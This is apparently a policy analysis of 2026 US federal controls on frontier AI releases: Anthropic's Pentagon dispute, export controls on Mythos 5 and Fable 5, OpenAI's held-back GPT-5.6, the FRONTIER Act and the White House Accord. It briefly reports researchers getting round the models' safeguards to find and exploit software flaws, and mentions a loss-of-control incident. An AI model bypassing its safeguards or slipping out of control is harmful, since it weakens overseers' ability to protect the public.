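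A closer comparison is a doctor who has accepted a patient and can withdraw only after giving reasonable notice. Anthropic's offers to help with a transition would probably meet that standard. Its restrictions also concerned particular acts, like those that conscience laws let doctors refuse, and the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions in advance.

Luckey's concern is strongest when someone has to interpret the terms during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage restrictions. Amodei maintained that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.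 A supplier has less influence under a fixed ban than when it can grant exceptions case by case. But people can still disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous or surveillance is "mass", so a contract with such a ban needs to specify who decides.

The objection would also be stronger if the Pentagon had no other suppliers. Hegseth said it had many, so Anthropic could inconvenience it by refusing but could not stop it. The old arguments for an innkeeper's duty to serve, monopoly and urgent need, would be stronger if one developer were far ahead of the rest. There were signs of such a lead within weeks. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it wanted to use for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

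Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued more bluntly that no government would tolerate a private company with power to rival its army, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin replied that predicting what a powerful government will do does not justify its actions. He also doubted that fear of a rival power explained the Pentagon's behaviour. A government with that fear would presumably deal with the whole industry instead of singling out one company, since OpenAI and xAI would be no less of a threat despite offering the government looser terms.

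Rozenshtein thinks that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had done so. Legislation would also answer Luckey's objection better than an "all lawful uses" clause does, because elected legislators would decide which uses are lawful. A law against autonomous killing or mass domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's contract could restrict only the use of its own models.

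## Federal control of model releases and the bills to replace it, June to December 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models. The Pentagon, which had wanted the company to supply more, had excluded it from military supply three months earlier. Two weeks after the restrictions, the government asked OpenAI to hold back the full release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. No statute makes a federal agency responsible for approving AI models, and President Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing in an executive order ten days before the restrictions on Anthropic.

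### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2 in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April, which was unusually good at hacking. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed signing an almost identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the ceremony.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials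 to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait much longer.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days for that period, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer stops officials from citing that section as authority for a licence, but not from using powers they have under other laws. Another clause says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

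### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop chip companies from selling to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

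This letter was much broader. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using this method could get a model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

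Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. Both accounts could be true, because an ordinary weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking.

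The department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the government wants to prevent.

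The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that these powers reach so far. The Act covers technology necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. Anthropic's customers also use the model over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that such remote access to software was not an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover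 it. The military-intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied the same restrictions to Canadians and Russians.

The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. After the controls were withdrawn, a court had little practical reason left to decide that question.

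### A limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. On June 26, the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, it instead launched the model for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

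On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch by OpenAI. The 12-day delay probably did OpenAI little harm, but it showed that the company would wait for the government's agreement even when the government had only made a request.

In late July, officials sent the leading developers a draft of the framework that the June order required and asked for comment, according to a report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

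### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

Adam Conner had already argued against the framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

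Kessler's testimony supports Conner's argument. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

Conner also worries about favouritism. A president could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical but hard to rule out while the framework is secret. Even so, Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects mainly to letting one president make such decisions alone and in secret.

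The administration can point to the text of the order, which lets developers choose whether to take part. It can also say it acted with restraint, since it withdrew the export controls within three weeks and cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two. The security argument is serious, because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Giving it first to banks, hospitals and utilities lets them make repairs before criminals can use it. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI discovers. Keeping some of the tests secret also makes sense, because a developer that knew a test could train a model to do badly on it.

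These arguments justify early access, and perhaps a short delay, but they do not make the arrangement voluntary. A developer has only a formal choice if it knows the government will use export controls when it stays out. The critics' label fits June and July well. It is less certain that the government had a standing licensing system after that, because the public evidence is mainly an order to one company, a request to another and a document that outsiders have not seen.

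### Criteria, reasons, hearings and courts

The federal controls of 2026 had very little of the process that normally comes with a statutory licence: published criteria, reasons for a refusal, a hearing and a right to go to court.

The NSA's threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished, so a company outside the discussions cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, whereas Dr Dent knew that he could qualify by passing an examination.

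The government did not publish the June 12 letter or explain it publicly at the time. Just Security noted that this led some people to wonder whether officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The public learned of GPT-5.6's delay from OpenAI and of its clearance from the press.

An is-informed letter requires no hearing and, Kessler told Congress, no formal agreement from other departments. An application for an export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy Departments for review, so imposing a licence requirement by letter takes fewer officials than granting a licence under it. Anthropic negotiated with the department for about two and a half weeks, but with the same officials who had restricted it.

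Going to court would also have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down unreasonable agency decisions. A company must instead show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no order to challenge. A case could also have taken longer than the export controls lasted. They were in place for 18 days, while Anthropic waited more than five months for the first final ruling on its supply chain designations.

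Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary export category, so that every developer would know what the controls cover. On November 16, the department addressed a related problem publicly by issuing an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. But Just Security points out that private letters to individual companies may be all the department has unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

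In its response to the letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt at such a process is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. The text, in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations into three groups:

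- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows that framework.
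- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

Most of this resembles the state laws, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law with a weak one. The bill also counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law does not seem to have required.

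The registration rule is much like New York's, with no test to pass, but the penalty for ignoring it would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

The bill would require verifiers, but not developers, to hold a licence. To get one, a verifier would have to show the department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which they might otherwise lack because developers choose their own verifiers. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

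Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an unusual standard for safety regulation. Being exceptionally useful does not help an aircraft pass an FAA test, but under this bill a model that might cure many diseases could be allowed a risk that would disqualify a less promising one. Forecasts of such benefits are at least as uncertain as forecasts of the harm, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

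A verifier could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to answer within 14 days, and the verifier would then say whether the answer was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to respond or for misleading the government, but none specifically for rejecting the advice. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed this model of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

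The thresholds could also cause two problems. The bill covers a company only if it meets both the states' revenue test and a new spending test, so it still misses one that spends billions but sells almost nothing. The department could raise the thresholds but never lower them, even though matching a given model takes less and less computing power.

### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its thresholds for a catastrophe are the same as California's. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

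The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. He could skip the notice if the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. Suppose the Act had been in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, that he had used it without notice, and that the company had responded the same day:

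- The Secretary would have had to answer a request to lift the order by June 26.
- He would have had to hold a hearing and decide its outcome by July 12. At the hearing he would have had to show Anthropic the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order.
- If he had decided on that last day, the order would have lapsed on July 19 unless he replaced it with a final one.
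- A final order would have needed written findings and lasted 90 days, with renewals allowed only on new findings. Anthropic could then have challenged it in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The actual controls ended on June 30. Under the bill, Anthropic would have known much sooner what it was accused of and what would satisfy the government, but it might not have had a hearing decision by then. Before the order became final, a court could have reviewed it only on a claim that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. For short restrictions, the bill improves the government's explanation much more than the chance of an independent review.

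It is also meant to prevent a repeat of the June letter. It would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that a model might reach foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give that reason instead of an imminent catastrophe and argue that the export laws still applied. The clause would also do little about informal requests such as the one to OpenAI, because it makes unauthorised restrictions unenforceable and those requests are unenforceable already.

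The bill does not let the government order a company to train or release a model. An emergency order may describe repairs that would get the restrictions lifted, but the company could abandon the model instead. Like California's law, the bill leaves developers free to refuse military work.

### Other proposals

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and for voluntarily reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would regulate design by requiring the most powerful systems to have a way to shut them down.

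On July 17 Bloomberg reported that the administration might instead create an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. A firm that deals with the public generally must join, so membership works like a licence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and hears appeals from its decisions, and a firm can then challenge the outcome in court.

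Copying this arrangement would raise the problem that ended the Kansas medical law of 1879, which let private societies control entry to a profession. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI version would presumably need similar supervision. It would also have far fewer members, so a handful of direct competitors could judge one another's models. Such a body could apply shared safety standards, which OpenAI proposed in November, but companies would first have to agree on a measure that works for all their models.

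The table compares these proposals with the controls the government used. The FINRA row is based on the assumption that the new body would closely follow FINRA's model.

| | Who decides | When | Test | Appeal | Could it make a developer build or release a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Commerce Secretary | After release | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Limited court review | No, they only restricted access |
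| Framework under the June order | The NSA on coverage, the developer formally on release | Before trusted partners get the model | Classified cyber tests | No rights under the order | No, but officials help choose who gets it early |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed verifier | At least every six months | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer can reply and reject the advice | No |
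| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | Any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal court after a final order | No, though repairs may be the price of resuming |
| Body modelled on FINRA | An industry-funded regulator | At entry, and afterwards through supervision | The body's own rules, with federal approval | Internal panel, federal agency, then court | No, since a member can leave the business |
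| Anthropic's principles | The government, under a statute | When a deployment is unsafe | Clear rules based on technical facts | A fair process, with details left to Congress | No, the power is to block |

The early release to trusted partners is the part of the framework that comes closest to making a developer supply someone. A company that wants a quick public launch has a strong reason to accept the partners officials suggest. If the government insisted on particular recipients, the framework would begin to impose a duty to serve, even though participation was still formally voluntary.

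### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

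Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check it, and an independent committee of the board would oversee both the monitoring and the checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The Accord leaves companies to develop shared standards at regular meetings and says lawmakers might later adopt the measures.

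The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

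These are dates for setting up an inspection system, and a company could meet all of them without changing a model or delaying a release. The auditors are also due a month before the standards. That order can work if the auditors help improve the standards, but each company will still largely decide what its own auditor measures. The Accord gives the government no new power to stop a release, so it does not resolve the questions about the unpublished framework.

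### Congress after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 and later split up. Eleven bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

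By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, displacing much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

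The elections on November 3 strengthened her position. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That month, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports and for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

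Democrats had not agreed on who would write the law. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. Any bill the old Congress does not pass by early January must be reintroduced in the new one.

Democrats will also need some Republican votes. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than they will have. If Trump vetoed a bill limiting his control over releases, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.
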